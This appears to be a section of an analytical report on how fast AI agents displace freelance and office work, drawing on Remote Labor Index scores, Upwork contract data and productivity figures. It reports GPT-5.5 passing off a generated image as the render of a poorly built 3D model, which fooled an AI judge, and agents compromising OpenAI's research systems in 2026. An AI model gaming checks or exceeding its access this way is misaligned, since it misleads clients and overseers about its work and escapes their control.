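Agents can be valuable to OpenAI even when they need supervision. A researcher can start four, correct each of them once, and still finish more than before. But someone has to notice when an agent is going wrong, which limits how much labour it can save. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but they also had more computing power, so agents may not account for all of the increase. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents did.

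### Projects that a client would pay for

Much of the evidence about agents beyond software comes from tests. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test of whether agents can complete entire freelance projects to the standard of the professionals who originally did them. The 240 projects come from the freelance platform Upwork and include architectural drawings, advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if a majority think a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

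The scores hardly moved for months. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best agents were still below 5%. Scores then rose quickly. The November result comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard | Odds of success |
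|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1 to 23 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1 to 5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

The leading model's score more than doubled in one release, from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. This is the closest thing to a jump in any of the measurements of agents. The change is too large to be due to chance, since random variation in a sample of 240 projects is only about 6 percentage points either way.

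A better test procedure explains part of the rise over the whole year. By July, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with Scale, had given agents stronger software and a second agent that criticised their drafts. It had also raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* doesn't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models. These changes were in place by July, so they are less likely to explain the increase since then.

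The centre says the score is doubling every three months, but it can double only once more before it passes 80%. The odds of success are a better measure of progress because they have no upper limit. They rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. By comparison, the odds rise by only about half each year on the MIT survey of written office tasks, and about sixfold a year on a METR-style curve with horizons doubling every four months.

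If the odds of success kept rising at last year's pace, the best agent would complete 90% of these projects by about September 2027 and 99% about nine months later. That would be faster than the 13 to 22 months that METR's curves imply for each additional nine of reliability. But the projection assumes that agents will improve as quickly on the hardest projects as on the easier ones. The test also isn't precise enough to confirm the projection, because evaluators disagree in about one case in 18, which would make it hard to distinguish 95% success from 99%.

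A 41% success rate is too low to leave an agent unattended on this work, but trying the agent first may now save money. Suppose a client gives a $200 project to an agent and hires a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. The client saves money if running the agent and checking its work cost less than the success rate times $200. That limit was $5 in October 2025 and is now about $83. A client could easily spend more than that if the agent used close to the $150 that the centre allowed Fable 5. For a project at the average price of $633, the limit is about $261.

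The client also has to recognise bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as human evaluators had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. At least 65% of the work it accepted was therefore not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 was supposed to make a 3D model of a bathroom and render a realistic picture from it. It made a poor model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead. A reviewer had to open the 3D model to notice this, which the AI judge couldn't do reliably.

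The results also complicate premise 1. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, because the type of work mattered more. They did relatively well at sound, images, reports and data retrieval, and badly where many files had to agree, as in a set of drawings for a house. Project length is therefore less likely to explain why the best agents scored 83% on OpenAI's GDPval test in March but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval includes office documents such as reports and spreadsheets, which are easier for agents to produce than a working set of architectural files.

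### Small jobs disappear first

Freelance work should respond to agents sooner than ordinary employment, because clients can stop commissioning projects without firing anyone. Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The data firm Vollna analysed over 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation.

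Entry-level projects have declined most. They made up almost 15% of Upwork's projects in 2024 and less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by a further 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects.

AI is a plausible cause, but the whole market is shrinking, so other factors, such as weak demand or competition from other platforms, may account for part of the fall. Clients may also be combining small jobs into larger ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while the average contract paid 13% less, so total spending on them rose by about 65%. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts, so neither is a neutral observer.

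Writing projects fell by almost a third in 2025, when the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. This timing doesn't fit well with a strict version of the threshold argument. Clients who wanted a short translation or a product description could ask a chatbot and check the answer themselves instead of paying a freelancer, so they didn't need an agent that could finish a whole project alone.

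If reliability on whole projects matters more from now on, the decline should spread to larger contracts. Agents became much better at whole projects only in the second half of 2026, so the Upwork figures for the first half are too early to show an effect.

### Where a jump would appear

For each data series, the table compares what a sudden change would look like with what has happened. The figures for the whole US economy come from the Federal Reserve economists and the survey of executives described at the start.

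| Series | What a jump would look like | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code written with AI at He's company | Most code within a year | Near zero to about 90% in ten months |
| Pull requests per developer there | A doubling within a few months of adoption | A doubling over ten months |
| Human review there | A fall to almost nothing | 89% to 68% |
| Releases among GitHub developers | An increase close to that in commits | 30%, compared with 180% for commits |
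| Remote Labor Index | From a few projects to most of them within two years | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
| Entry-level projects on Upwork | Half or more gone within a year or two, with the rest of the market steady | Down 29.3% in half a year, in a falling market |
| Firms' employment and productivity | Large changes at many firms in the same few years | No effect at nine in ten firms over three years |
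| US productivity | Growth far above its earlier range | About 2.2% a year since mid-2022 |

The use of AI to write code and the ability of agents to complete projects have both jumped, but the amount of finished software, the amount of human checking and the national economy have not. We would expect roughly this before the threshold in premise 2, when agents write most of the code and people are still responsible for the result. We would also expect it at this stage if change were gradual, so we can't yet use these data to distinguish the two views. National figures are particularly weak evidence because even the loss of a whole occupation would barely show in them.

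Microsoft researchers argue in the essay *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, revised November 2026) that most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within procedures designed for people. They don't think better agents alone will be enough to produce the largest effects, which they expect when firms rebuild those procedures around agents, as factory owners had to do for electric motors. They see this happening in coding before most other fields.

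They give examples rather than measure how fast firms change, but evidence from He's company offers some support. AI adoption raised output there by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If firms with old systems gain that little, much of the economy could still change slowly after agents become reliable. The researchers also expect that a new competitor built around agents could force established firms to adopt them quickly. Competition would then cause the sudden change, perhaps years after agents had passed the reliability threshold.

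Rothschild and colleagues also think that most firms will keep agents in advisory roles until monitoring, legal responsibility and responses to failure have become routine. The incidents of 2026 may have made firms more cautious. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. A manager reading about this may conclude that an unattended agent could do far more damage than a wrong refund would. If that raised the expected cost of an escaped error tenfold, the break-even rule would require one more nine of reliability, and the firm would keep checking for another year or two.
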